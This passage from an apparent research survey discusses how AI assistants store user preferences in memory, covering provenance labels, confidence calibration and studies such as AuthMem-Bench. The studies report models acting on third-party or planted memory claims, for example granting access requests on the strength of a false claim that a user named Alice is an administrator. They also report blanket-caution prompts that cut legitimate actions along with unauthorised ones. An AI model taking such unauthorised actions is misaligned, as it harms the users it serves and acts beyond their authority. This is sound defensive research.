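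Their model splits the user into two selves. The impulsive self finds each item appealing with probability p, and whenever it does, the user moves straight on to the next item. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. After each item, there is a probability q that the reflective self still wants more. It gets an average value v̄ from each item it wants, and each item costs it W, the value of doing something else. On average, a user who visits the platform consumes

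1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

items, and the reflective self gains

(v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The term p/(1 − p) is the number of extra items that the reflective self didn't want, so it increases consumption and reduces the benefit. Suppose v̄ is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8. If nothing appeals to the impulsive self (p = 0), the user consumes 5 items and gains 10. If p rises to 0.9, the user consumes 14 items and gains only 1. The platform would see engagement climb until p passes about 0.91, when the gain turns negative and the reflective self, which decides whether to visit at all, stays away.

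Use and benefit can also diverge when no one is acting on impulse, for example when someone has to watch a long series of instructional videos because no short one is available. But if none of the items is very compulsive and all are about equally valuable, maximising use comes close to maximising benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this case to salad, which a host can safely refill.

The model shows what can happen but not how often, and it is built on the assumption that a person's real wishes are those of their reflective self. Someone who thinks people's snacking is as much a part of them as their resolutions will find it less persuasive. The model still gives a reason to keep statements identifiable, even when there are few of them. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms survey some users and check whether satisfaction rises with use. A small number of answers can then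 show how far to trust a much larger amount of behavioural data, but only if the system has kept the two separate.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, looked for such a gap on Twitter. In February 2023 they collected, for each of 806 users, the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users then answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see others like it.

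Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with its engagement-based algorithm than with tweets in chronological order. Yet overall, users valued the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, and they valued its political tweets less, by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24). Engagement was therefore a poor guide to which political tweets users said they wanted.

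Milli and colleagues then used stated preferences to re-rank the roughly twenty tweets each user had judged, and kept the top ten. These were happier, less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's selection, but also more one-sided, because the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets from the other side. Hostility fell because there were fewer attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

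This drawback may partly reflect the small pool of tweets, since the algorithm had picked about half of them and the pool may have included few civil tweets from political opponents. When Milli and colleagues used hostility to break ties between equally wanted tweets, they sharply reduced hostile content without showing users more tweets from their own side. Still, a system can do harm by granting a wish it has recorded accurately, and labeling the entry would not prevent that.

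### How well stated priorities predict ratings

Social media posts differ greatly from an assistant's answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, October 2026) comes closer by analysing people's ratings of AI answers, using the original PRISM data from late 2023. The 1,396 people in its sample scored, from 0 to 100, how important it was to them that an AI have qualities such as being factual, helpful, creative and safe. The study uses seven such qualities. Participants then held a median of six conversations. Up to four models answered the opening message of each conversation, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. This produced 29,347 rated answers from 21 models.

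Length had the strongest link with ratings, although the survey hadn't asked about it. Among answers to the same message, one that was a standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher when other measured features were equal. Chen, Zheng and Zhu also chose a feature of the text to represent each quality in the survey, and tested whether people who cared more about a quality rewarded its feature more. On average, they found no detectable difference.

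That result is only weak evidence against stated preferences, because the text features were crude. The researchers measured "factual and informative" by counting numbers and capitalised words. When they instead used other participants' opinions of each model, the stated priorities did match the ratings. People who put relatively more weight on a quality tended to favour models that others had found strong on it.

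Concrete requests were more informative about length. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, even though the coding rules caught only about a fifth of such requests. A request like "Keep it short" is also much closer to what an assistant would store than a score of 88 for factuality.

The researchers then tried to predict how each person would order the answers in conversations the model hadn't seen. A model with no personal information ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. The table shows how much some additions changed this accuracy.

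| What they added or changed | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Stated priorities, combined with text features | −0.23 |
| Stated priorities, combined with others' opinions of the models | +0.02 |
| Weights learned from the person's own ratings | −0.02 |
| Requests and comments from the person's other conversations | +0.13 |
| A better general model, still with no personal information | +1.11 |

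Only the last two gains are distinguishable from zero, and the smaller one is less certain because the researchers made twelve such comparisons without correcting for multiple testing. Neither asking people about their priorities nor learning from their ratings detectably improved the predicted order. People did differ in stable ways, but six conversations were too few to estimate those differences reliably. When the researchers estimated each person's weights separately from two halves of their conversations, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.02. A guess from three restaurant bookings also rests on few observations, far fewer than the 90 choices per person in the study by Chung and colleagues.

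The models in PRISM had instructions to keep answers under 50 words, so differences that matter in longer answers may not have shown up. The ratings also involved taste, so they don't cover limits such as not eating meat, which a person states as a rule and not as a prediction of how they will rate a dish.

### Predicting a choice and being entitled to act on it

Much of the argument about stated and inferred preferences confuses the question of which source better predicts what the user will choose with the question of which one entitles the assistant to act. The experiments mostly address prediction, where the better source depends on the kind and amount of evidence. Many deliberate choices can predict better than a general description, and a concrete request can predict better than a list of priorities, but a handful of observations may add nothing.

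Suppose the traveller said "I don't eat meat" but has since ordered chicken twice. A system built to predict the next order might well pick chicken. An assistant placing the order should still leave meat out or ask, because it is up to the traveller to lift the limit. An assistant could also be 95% sure that a user would turn down a sales pitch and still not have permission to decline every future one. But it hardly needs permission to decide which of ten restaurants to list first, and a good guess may be more useful for that than a vague statement.

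Participants in *PRISM-X* made a similar distinction. They rated the inferred methods higher for usefulness than for comfort or their sense of control, and chat history in particular gained on usefulness and lost on control. The distinction wasn't sharp, since people who found a method useful generally felt comfortable with it too. But it suggests that more accurate inferences alone won't be enough for users to accept an assistant acting on them.

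For this reason, a single confidence score can't replace a record of where a preference came from. The score can indicate how likely the traveller is to want a quiet restaurant, but not whether the traveller asked for one. A blended profile may be good enough for ranking a list, but an assistant that books, buys or declines things for people needs a record of what they decided and what it inferred. None of these studies compares the three designs on the same users, so the case for labelled entries rests more on this reasoning than on a measured advantage. Models also have to preserve the labels each time they rewrite the memory, and experiments on lost source authority suggest that they often fail to do so.

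## Writing a memory entry without losing its source

An assistant can best record where a preference came from when it first writes the entry, while the original message is still in its prompt. If it stores only "prefers hotels outside the centre", anyone who checks the entry later has only that phrase to judge it by. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how AI agents keep track of their evidence, recommends attaching the source, the date, the supporting evidence and a history of changes to every entry.

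### What to record

The entry should start from the user's exact words. *SLICE-Mem* (2026) describes a memory system that requires the model to copy one to three passages from the user's message, character for character. A program can check whether each passage occurs in the message, so it is hard for the model to invent evidence. The model can still quote selectively. If a user writes "I used to love hotels by the station", the model could copy only "love hotels by the station" and wrongly record a current preference. Copying the whole sentence avoids this mistake.

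A link to the message is also useful, since a reply such as "Fine, book it" is hard to interpret without the messages before it. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026) describes a phone assistant whose memory links each summary to a complete record of the dialogue. If the user deletes the chat, the link stops working but a quotation in the memory entry remains, which creates a privacy problem.

The entry also needs to name the speaker. Chat logs already label each message as coming from the user, the assistant or a tool such as a calendar, but the sender didn't always write the text. The source of the pasted job description in the study by Monteiro and colleagues, for example, should be recorded as "job description the user pasted", not just "user".

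The system should label each memory entry by type. *From Agent Traces to Trust* separates raw observations, extracted facts, inferred memories and revised memories. For preferences, the labels "observation", "stated" and "inferred" cover most cases.

An entry should also keep the user's hedges and the date of the message. "I might go vegetarian after the summer" is a stated preference, but a tentative one, and recording it as "is going vegetarian" would overstate it. Without the date, someone reading the entry a year later wouldn't know which summer the user meant.

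An inferred entry should list the observations it is based on. If the traveller later explains that one of the quiet restaurants was for a colleague who is hard of hearing, the system can find the conclusion that relied on that booking and reconsider it.

Full records for the traveller's three entries might look like this, with invented dates and details:

| Field | Food | Restaurants | Hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
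| Entry | Doesn't eat meat | May prefer quiet restaurants | Accepted a hotel outside the centre for a trip to Lisbon |
| Kind | Stated | Inferred | Observation |
| Who said it | The traveller | Nobody; the memory model concluded it | The assistant suggested it and the traveller agreed |
| Source words | "I don't eat meat" | None | "Fine, book it", in reply to the offer of a cheaper hotel |
| Date | 3 March 2026 | Concluded on 14 June 2026 | 20 September 2026 |
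| Evidence | Link to the message | Bookings on 9 March, 2 May and 14 June | Links to the suggestion and the reply |
| The assistant may use it to | Leave out meat dishes without asking | Decide which restaurants to list first | Recall what happened on that trip |

The hotel entry is an observation because a single "fine" isn't enough evidence of a lasting preference. If the traveller later asks for somewhere quiet away from the centre, the system can add that as a stated preference and leave the observation unchanged.

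The last row gives each entry's source authority, meaning what the assistant may use it for, given who or what it came from. Authority is separate from how likely the entry is to be true. A working system would also record a confidence level, the situations in which the preference applies and whether the entry is still current. The answering model usually needs only the entry, its kind and its permitted use, which fit on one line. The assistant can look up the rest when it matters.

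### How rewriting removes the source

These records are only useful if later steps preserve them, and sometimes ordinary code drops them. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a system that stored lessons from an AI agent's past tasks. Its consolidation step rebuilt each merged entry from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped any source information that wasn't on the list, including a tag that another team relied on. The developers fixed this and added an automated test to check that the information is kept.

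This is harder to guarantee when a language model rewrites free text. In August 2026 Zhan and colleagues published AuthMem-Bench, a test of how often models lose the source in this step. They started with 50 customer-service conversations about flights, shopping and phone accounts, and made seven pairs of variants from each. In one variant of each pair the user makes a claim, and in the other someone else makes the same claim and the user never adopts it. The rest of the conversation is the same, so the only difference the memory has to capture is who made the claim.

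In one pair of conversations, the user asks about the cancellation policy for a reservation. In the first, the user adds "My home city is Asterhaven." In the second, the user doesn't mention a home city, but the policy lookup tool also returns a third-party report that it is Asterhaven. A faithful memory of the second conversation would be "A third-party report says that the user's home city is Asterhaven." If the model instead stores "The user's home city is Asterhaven," it has wrongly recorded a report as a fact about the user.

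Zhan and colleagues tested seven sets of memory-writing instructions with seven models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They adapted five sets from the memory products Mem0, LangMem, Graphiti and Letta, and wrote the other two themselves. They tested only the instructions, so the results don't reflect any safeguards elsewhere in those products. Another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, judged the stored entries. Two more models rechecked a large sample that included the doubtful cases, and a majority vote among the three would have changed 0.57% of all outcomes.

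Wrongful upgrades occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations, and in 17.8% of cases on average. The worst combination, Letta's instructions with Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 44.3%.

### Why a low rate can be misleading

The average upgrade rate of 17.8% makes the models look more careful than they were. In 74.0% of cases they stored nothing about the claim, so they could not upgrade it. When they did store it, they dropped the source more than two-thirds of the time. GPT-5.5 had the lowest average rate, 5.2%, but it stored only 11.2% of the claims. GPT-5.5 with an older set of Mem0 instructions was the only combination with no upgrades, and it stored none of the claims.

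The same methods that forgot unconfirmed reports also failed to store 38.5% of the claims that users had made themselves. Forgetting an unconfirmed report may be no loss, but forgetting that a traveller said "I don't eat meat" is not much better for the traveller than misattributing the statement.

The instructions made more difference than the overall rates suggest. One set, modelled on Mem0, told the model not to add source information, while LangMem's told it to qualify anything uncertain or reported. Both produced wrongful upgrades in about 16% of all cases, but among the claims that models stored, the rate was 96% with the Mem0-style instructions and 47% with LangMem's. With LangMem's instructions, models stored about twice as many of these claims and kept the source for about half of them.

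To separate forgetting from misattribution, Zhan and colleagues started with the simplest instructions, tagged the claim, and told the model to store it. The share of unconfirmed claims that the models kept rose from 25.3% to 83.5%, and wrongful upgrades rose from 21.6% to 55.8% of all cases. When the instructions also said to record who had said what and whether the user had endorsed it, the models kept almost as many claims (82.5%), but wrongful upgrades fell to 9.9%.

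Zhan and colleagues conclude that the main weakness lies in the underlying models. But judging by their figures, the instructions seem to matter at least as much for strong models. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average rate under the ordinary instructions, 30.4%, but made only 2 wrongful upgrades in 350 cases under the source-aware ones, so it could evidently keep track of the source when told to. GPT-5.4 mini still made 104 under the source-aware instructions. The 9.9% average may also be too low for everyday use, because tags pointed the model to the relevant claim, and real conversations have no such tags.

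### From a stored sentence to an action

A misattributed entry does harm only if the assistant acts on it. Zhan and colleagues tested this by giving each model a ready-made memory and a later request that left out a necessary detail, such as the city in a profile update. The model could fill in the detail from memory or ask for it. Using the memory was correct if the user had supplied the claim in it and unauthorised if someone else had.

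When the memory didn't mention the source, models had no way to tell the cases apart, and they took the unauthorised action in 50.3% of cases and the legitimate one in 49.4%. Adding the source in words, as in "A third-party report says", reduced unauthorised actions only to 40.5%. A correct authority label reduced them to 5.8%, while legitimate actions rose slightly to 53.9%.

The labels were "Authorized" for claims the user had made or endorsed, "Attested" for the assistant's own assertions, and "Unendorsed" for material from tools. The prompt also explained what each label allowed. For example, an unendorsed claim couldn't settle a detail of an important action unless the user confirmed it. Models that were given the source only in words didn't get this explanation, so the test shows that a label and a rule work well together, but not how much the label adds to the rule.

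Blanket caution reduced legitimate actions as well as unauthorised ones. A general warning that the memory might be unreliable cut unauthorised actions to 26.2% and legitimate ones to 26.1%, and marking every entry as unendorsed cut both to 5.1%. A system that merges entries needs a more selective rule, such as the one in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026), which gives a conclusion no more authority than its least authoritative source.

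The table compares third-party reports with the cases most like the traveller's hotel, where a suggestion could turn into a preference or a decision. The first two columns of figures show wrongful upgrades under the seven ordinary sets of instructions, and the last three show how often models took the unauthorised action.

| What the model could confuse | Upgraded, all cases | Upgraded, if kept | Acted on, no source | Acted on, source in words | Acted on, correct label |
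|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party report with a fact about the user | 39.1% | 71.5% | 52.3% | 45.4% | 4.0% |
| Outside suggestion with a user's preference | 3.3% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 19.4% | 2.6% |
| Assistant's suggestion with a user's decision | 13.0% | 47.4% | 68.0% | 62.6% | 17.7% |
| All seven types | 17.8% | 68.5% | 50.3% | 40.5% | 5.8% |

Models rarely turned an outside suggestion into a preference, and wording that revealed the source helped a good deal. The assistant's own suggestions were a bigger problem. Models acted on them in 62.6% of cases even when the memory described them as the assistant's, and a correct label didn't stop this entirely. These actions were low-risk changes to profile settings, which may have made the models less cautious.

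These rates depend heavily on the system. The two agents that Chen and colleagues tested did much worse with proposals that users had ignored. The user in AuthMem-Bench also never accepts the suggestion. The traveller, however, accepted the hotel once, and neither study settles how much authority that acceptance should carry.

### Labels that the system assigns itself

A deployed assistant isn't given correct labels, so Zhan and colleagues also tested a complete system that had to produce them. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the memories. Qwen3.7-Max then read the original conversation and picked the message that best supported each entry, and a simple program labelled the entry according to who had sent that message. Finally, Gemini received the later request with the labelled memories.

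This system took the unauthorised action in 59 of 350 cases (16.9%) without labels and in none with predicted labels. The share of legitimate actions was almost unchanged, at 39.7% without labels and 40.0% with them. On the 70 pairs set aside for a final test, unauthorised actions fell from 10 to none. Zhan and colleagues put the upper limit for the true rate at about 7%, because all the pairs come from only 50 conversations. The predicted labels matched a reference model's labels for 98.7% of the 4,453 stored entries.

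This is the best evidence so far that labelling memories by source is practical. The labelling worked because the system assigned labels while it still had the original messages. Labels couldn't bring back anything the system had failed to store, including more than a quarter of the claims users made.

The result is weaker evidence about preferences. All the tasks are customer-service actions, such as changing a booking or updating a profile, and none involves choosing which restaurants to list or what tone to write in. Of the 59 unauthorised actions, 47 came from third-party reports and outside procedures, and only 7 from suggestions.

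Labels based on the sender also can't separate a statement from an inference. If a system concludes that the traveller likes quiet restaurants, its best evidence might be a message in which the traveller asked for a booking. The entry would then be labelled "Authorized", just like a direct statement such as "I don't eat meat". The traveller's records therefore have separate fields for who said something and whether it is stated or inferred.

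### When "probably" disappears

A model can attribute a remark to the right person and still make it sound more certain than it was. Kwon (2026) examined this in *Manufactured Confidence* with an access-control task, where it is easy to see whether a model relied on a stored sentence. In the task, Alice has the low clearance of a "viewer", but the memory contains a false claim that Alice is an administrator. The model decides whether to grant requests, deny them or pass them to a human.

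Kwon gave Mem0 and LangMem five versions of a claim that Alice had become an admin. One came at the end of a complaint about a coffee machine: "Alice made admin last Friday, anyway talk soon." Mem0 stored "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026", and LangMem stored "Alice was promoted to admin last week." Both products turned all five versions into plain statements of fact, whereas a third store kept each message word for word.

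This comparison is weaker than it looks. Kwon describes the remarks as hedged, but none of the five contains a word like "probably", so the products mostly lost who was speaking and the casual setting. The main measure also counted an entry as rewritten only if it lacked words such as "said" or "user:". The word-for-word store put "user:" before every message, which guaranteed it a perfect score.

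A smaller test of another product, Zep, is more informative about hedges. Zep stored a plain fact for 11 of 12 people when the message used "rumor has it", but for none of them when it used "probably". Models seem able to treat "probably" as part of the claim and "rumor has it" as wording that can be dropped.

The example also shows why an entry should record the date of the message. Mem0 converted "last Friday" to a date that a reader can still interpret months later, whereas the "last week" in LangMem's entry becomes misleading almost immediately.

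Kwon then put differently worded versions of the false claim into the prompts of five models. When the claim was a flat statement, all five granted every request that an administrator's clearance would cover, which was 81% of the total. Attributing the claim to a user lowered the rate substantially in only one model, Claude Haiku 4.5 (to 47%), and citing a made-up "system of record" lowered it in none. Adding "probably" cut the rate to zero in two Claude models and to between 24% and 40% in the other three. Adding "recorded but never verified" cut it to 1% or less in all five. But four of the models treated "reportedly" exactly like a flat statement.

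These models are old, and more capable ones may interpret hedges better. In an additional test, GPT-5.4 never acted on claims hedged with words like "probably", and acted on rumours and other hearsay only 5% of the time.

Kwon concludes that models respond to how confident a sentence sounds and not to its source. But in AuthMem-Bench, models do respond to the source when the prompt explains what each source allows them to do, and Kwon's attributions came with no such explanation. In both studies, simply mentioning the source in the sentence does too little.

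Adding a warning to a confident sentence didn't work well either. When Kwon attached an "unverified" tag to Mem0's entry, unauthorised grants fell from 72% to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model. Instructing the models to distrust the memory and escalate stopped the unauthorised grants, but it also made them refer every request to a human, even when the memory was correct. Expressing the uncertainty in the claim itself worked better, so the traveller's record says "May prefer quiet restaurants" rather than "Prefers quiet restaurants (unverified)".

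Kwon tested a short addition to the memory-writing instructions that told the model to keep hedges and attributions and never to make a tentative claim sound more certain. It cut wrongful grants from 45% to 10%, and models still acted on statements that had been firm from the start. The test was small, and the model still dropped some hedges. Access to a second source was more reliable, and three models made no wrongful grants when they could check the memory against a staff directory. Preferences have no such directory, but an assistant can go back to the original message or ask the user.

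### Writing and reading by the same rule

A mark in the memory works only if the model that reads it knows what it means. Miao, Zhu and Jiang (2026) give an example from translation in *Provenance Loss and Repair in Multilingual Compaction*. A customer writes "I was exhausted" in English, and the assistant saves a note in Spanish, where "exhausted" is *agotado* for a man and *agotada* for a woman. The customer hasn't mentioned gender, but the model often picks a form anyway. The note can look the same for another customer who has stated their gender. A later reader must either believe both notes, and sometimes accept a guess, or believe neither and lose a fact.

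Stated and inferred preferences cause the same difficulty when an assistant stores them in the same form. In tests with 300 pairs of messages, five models recovered 90% of stated details when they had the original message but only 34% when they had just the note.

To repair this, the model that writes the note uses a double form, *agotado/a*, whenever the customer hasn't stated their gender, and the model that reads the note is given the rule that a single form means the customer has stated it. An automatic check also looks for single forms that the message doesn't support. Miao and colleagues scored the results with F1, which falls both when a model adds something nobody stated and when it misses something somebody did. For the largest Gemma model they tested, the score rose from 38.2 to 91.5. It was 53.7 without the reading rule and 76.6 with the reading rule alone.

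The smallest model often ignored the writing rule, and a fifth of its notes on unstated details still used a single form after the automatic check. Because the reading rule was to trust single forms, the model asserted unstated details in 27.0% of cases, up from 2.3% before the repair. An assistant that takes the label "stated" to mean the user said something would have the same problem if the model writing the entries used the label carelessly.

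### Storing the evidence apart from the claim

Instructions and labels still rely on a model to follow them. Another approach is to build the store so that a claim can't exist without its evidence. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, describe such a system, called MemIR, which they published in May. It stores three kinds of item:

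- Evidence consists of passages copied word for word from the conversation.
- Retrieval cues are names, times and short labels for events, which help the system find things.
- Claims are single sentences that a model writes from the evidence, and only these count as facts.

Every cue and every claim x has to satisfy

∅ ≠ sup(x) ⊆ S

where S is the set of copied passages and sup(x) is the set that supports x. In other words, each item must point to at least one real passage. A claim can cite up to three, so it could link "Fine, book it" to the suggestion that came before.

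When a question arrives, MemIR searches all three kinds of item. A matching passage or cue counts only towards the claims linked to it, and the system discards it if it has none. MemIR then selects the most useful claims and gives them to the answering model with their evidence and dates. In one example, a user had planned something for 3 PM and later moved it to 4 PM. The search found both times, and the system used 4 PM as the answer and 3 PM as background.

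On BEAM-100K, a test with 400 questions about 20 very long dialogues, MemIR scored 48.3 on average and the next-best system 40.7. The improvement was larger for resolving contradictions (32.3 against 20.6) and for recognising that the history doesn't contain an answer (37.5 against 25.0). It was smaller for following preferences (71.4 against 68.1). On LoCoMo, another test of long conversations, MemIR led on most measures, but some rivals did better on questions that combine several facts. Writing all these items also takes more computation.

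The gains suggest that keeping evidence separate from claims needn't harm recall and may improve it. But these tests measure whether answers are correct, and a correct answer can still rest on a preference that the user never stated. MemIR also instructs the model to avoid words like "said" and "asked" and to write "the underlying fact" instead. This makes claims easier to search, but then only the linked passage shows who was speaking. The rule requires a claim to have evidence, but that evidence needn't be a statement by the user, so "The traveller prefers quiet restaurants" could pass by citing three bookings.

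Zhu and Wu (2026), in *Agent Zero Memory*, link answers as well as entries to their sources. Each item in their system has a date, a pointer to its evidence and an origin, which can be a dialogue, a document, manual entry or an inference. The answering model may cite only items it has opened, and it must decline to give an answer it can't support. The system scored 95.6% on LongMemEval, a test of memory across many conversations, but Zhu and Wu didn't test it without the origins or the citation rule, so it is unclear from the score whether either helped.

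The rule can stop a model from citing an entry it hasn't opened, but the model can still misread one that it has, so their claim that the rule makes fabrication structurally impossible is too strong. The entry may also be wrong. An answer can correctly cite "prefers hotels outside the centre" even if the hotel was the assistant's idea, and the traveller would have to follow the pointer back to the original messages to find that out.

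## Setting a confidence level for an inferred preference

The traveller's record lists three bookings as evidence of a preference for quiet restaurants, but it lacks a confidence level, which should give the probability that an entry is true of the user now. A stated preference can deserve less confidence than an inferred one. For example, a user who asked for low-salt recipes two years ago, while a parent was staying with them, probably no longer has that preference. Someone who has written to an assistant in Portuguese every day for a year almost certainly wants replies in Portuguese, even if they have never said so.

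A probability also needs a claim that could be false. In the sick-leave example, the tool built by Monteiro and colleagues attached its 78% to "May Feel Work Pressure While Sick". Almost anyone may feel that, so it's hard to see what the user could say to contradict it. The 78% would mean more if it applied to the claim that she does feel pressure. The traveller's entry can still read "May prefer quiet restaurants", since the hedge helps the model that answers, but the probability attached to it should be the probability that the traveller does prefer them.

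### From three bookings to a probability

Bayes' rule shows how evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose 30% of travellers prefer quiet restaurants. This prior probability puts the odds that this traveller has the preference at 0.30 to 0.70, or 3 to 7. Suppose also that people with the preference book a quiet restaurant for 40% of their dinners and other people for 20%. Each quiet booking is then twice as likely if the traveller has the preference, so its likelihood ratio is 2.

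If only the preference links the bookings, their ratios multiply. Three of them give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so the odds rise to 24 to 7, a probability of 24/31, or 0.77. If all three came from one trip with a tired colleague, they may amount to a single piece of evidence, in which case the probability reaches only 0.46. The table adds a direct statement, assuming the traveller is thirty times more likely to make it if it is true than if it is false.

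| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 | 3 to 7 | 0.30 |
| Three bookings that count as one | 2 | 6 to 7 | 0.46 |
| Three independent bookings | 8 | 24 to 7 | 0.77 |
| A direct statement | 30 | 90 to 7 | 0.93 |

These inputs are illustrative, and the results depend heavily on them. If each booking were 1.5 times as likely instead of twice as likely, three independent bookings would give a confidence of 0.59. If each were three times as likely, they would give 0.92.

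Some research systems have better data to work from. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes one that learns from data about many people which preferences tend to go together, then applies Bayes' rule to each answer a new user gives. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) uses a flight-booking task in which an ideal assistant updates its beliefs about a user's preferences after every choice. An ordinary assistant rarely has such data, and probably nobody has counted, for example, how often people who don't mind noise book quiet restaurants.

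### Errors in counting the evidence

Even with rough inputs, the calculation exposes some common mistakes, such as counting dependent evidence more than once. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) retells Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it.

Most evidence about users is less extreme than that, because two bookings on the same trip usually share some causes but not all. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much weight such evidence should get. In their test, a source gives three yes-or-no reports about a hidden fact, each with a 65% chance of being right. The more strongly the reports' errors are correlated, the less evidence three agreeing reports provide. The last column below applies their weights to the traveller's bookings. It is approximate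 because each booking is slightly stronger evidence than one of their reports.

| Correlation | Independent reports that three are worth | Probability for the traveller |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.77 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.58 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.46 |

When the prompt gave the correlation and the other numbers, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact answer in nearly all of 2,976 cases. Two smaller models did much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three completely dependent reports as 2.9 independent ones, and GPT-6 Luna often gave the prior as its answer.

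An assistant, however, never receives the correlation between a user's bookings. In a further test, Shao and colleagues described the dependence only in words and withheld some of the other numbers. The two strong models then matched the exact answer in 319 and 435 of 998 cases. The missing numbers made some misses almost unavoidable, so these scores don't measure reasoning alone. Strong models seem to have less trouble with the arithmetic than with knowing what to put into it.

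A popular remedy, instructing the model to count each source only once, helped Haiku when the reports were completely dependent. When the reports were independent, the instruction made the two strongest models worse because they discarded real evidence. It would be better to record what the bookings have in common, such as the trip and the company, and let the model judge from that. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that combining evidence reliably requires information about provenance and dependence, in addition to source labels and stated confidence.

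Another mistake is to ignore the base rate, the share of people who have the preference. If only 5% of travellers had it, three quiet bookings would give a confidence of 0.30 rather than 0.77, even though they fit the preference so well that 0.77 may seem cautious. It is also a mistake to rely too heavily on the base rate. An entry based only on what is typical of nurses or software engineers may be a reasonable guess about the group, but it isn't evidence about this user.

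A memory system can just as easily leave out evidence against a preference. If people who prefer quiet restaurants book them for 40% of dinners and other people do so for 20%, then a booking at a lively restaurant counts against the preference, with a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. Four lively bookings alongside the three quiet ones would lower the probability from 0.77 to 0.52. A system that searches only for supporting evidence would miss those four bookings and leave the probability at 0.77.

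Memory systems are especially prone to treating an earlier guess as evidence for the next one. Suppose the system stores the preference with a confidence of 0.77, then rereads the same three bookings overnight and updates from 0.77. The confidence rises to 0.96, although there is no new evidence. To prevent this, the system can recalculate from the original observations each time or keep track of which ones it has already counted. Bookings that the assistant itself suggested should also count for less.

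Models may be especially overconfident in their own earlier guesses. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models are more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user, whether or not the answers are correct. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced this overconfidence. A memory system could likewise present an inferred preference as the user's words when scoring it, but it would have to discard that version afterwards, because storing it would falsely record the guess as something the user said.

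### Testing confidence by asking users

A system's confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. Of 100 entries with a confidence of 0.7, about 70 should be true. To test this, a developer can draw a random sample of inferred entries at each confidence level and ask the users they describe whether each entry is true of them now. The table gives invented results for 50 entries.

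| Confidence | Entries checked | True, according to users | Share true | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 14 | 70% | 5.00 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 12 | 60% | 4.80 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 3 | 30% | 2.10 |
| All | 50 | 29 | 58% | 11.90 |

The two lower levels are well calibrated here, and the top one is overconfident. The last column leads to the Brier score, a common measure of how good a set of probabilities is:

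Brier score = (1/n) × Σ(p − y)²

Here n is the number of entries, p is the confidence in an entry, and y is 1 if the entry is true and 0 if it is false. At the top level, the 14 true entries each add (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and the 6 false ones each add (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, for a subtotal of 5.00. Dividing the total for all levels, 11.90, by the 50 entries gives a score of 0.238, where lower is better. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) explains that a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting what it really believes.

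A Brier score means little without a comparison. A system that gave every entry a confidence of 0.58, the share of entries that were true, would score 0.58 × 0.42 = 0.244, almost as good as 0.238. It would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which entries to rely on, because it lacks what *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls sharpness, the ability to separate likely claims from unlikely ones.

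*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) splits the score in a standard way that shows both qualities. In the example, the 0.244 falls by 0.022 because the three levels partly separate true entries from false ones, and rises by 0.016 because the top level is overconfident. If the developer relabelled the top level as 0.7, the 0.016 would disappear and the score would be 0.222.

A real test would need more entries, because with only 20 at the top confidence level, the true share of accurate entries could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 85%. The entries must also be specific, because a system can score well by storing remarks that are true of nearly everyone. The test should report results for statements and guesses separately, or many accurate paraphrases could hide a poor record on guesses.

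### General User Models

Shaikh and colleagues ran a test of this kind with real people. Their General User Model (GUM), mentioned earlier, writes statements about a person from what it observes on their computer. For each observation, the language model Llama 3.3 70B writes an explanation, then a statement about the user, and then rates its support for the statement from 1 to 10. GUM converts this rating to a confidence between 0 and 1. The researchers used ratings instead of the probabilities the model assigns to its own words because those probabilities tend to be overconfident.

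The prompt's instructions are to rate conservatively and to reserve 8 to 10 for "explicit, direct evidence" that the user is actively engaging with something. The rating therefore measures the amount and directness of the evidence, which isn't quite the same as the probability that the statement is true. In the Portuguese example, the conclusion is nearly certain even though the evidence is indirect.

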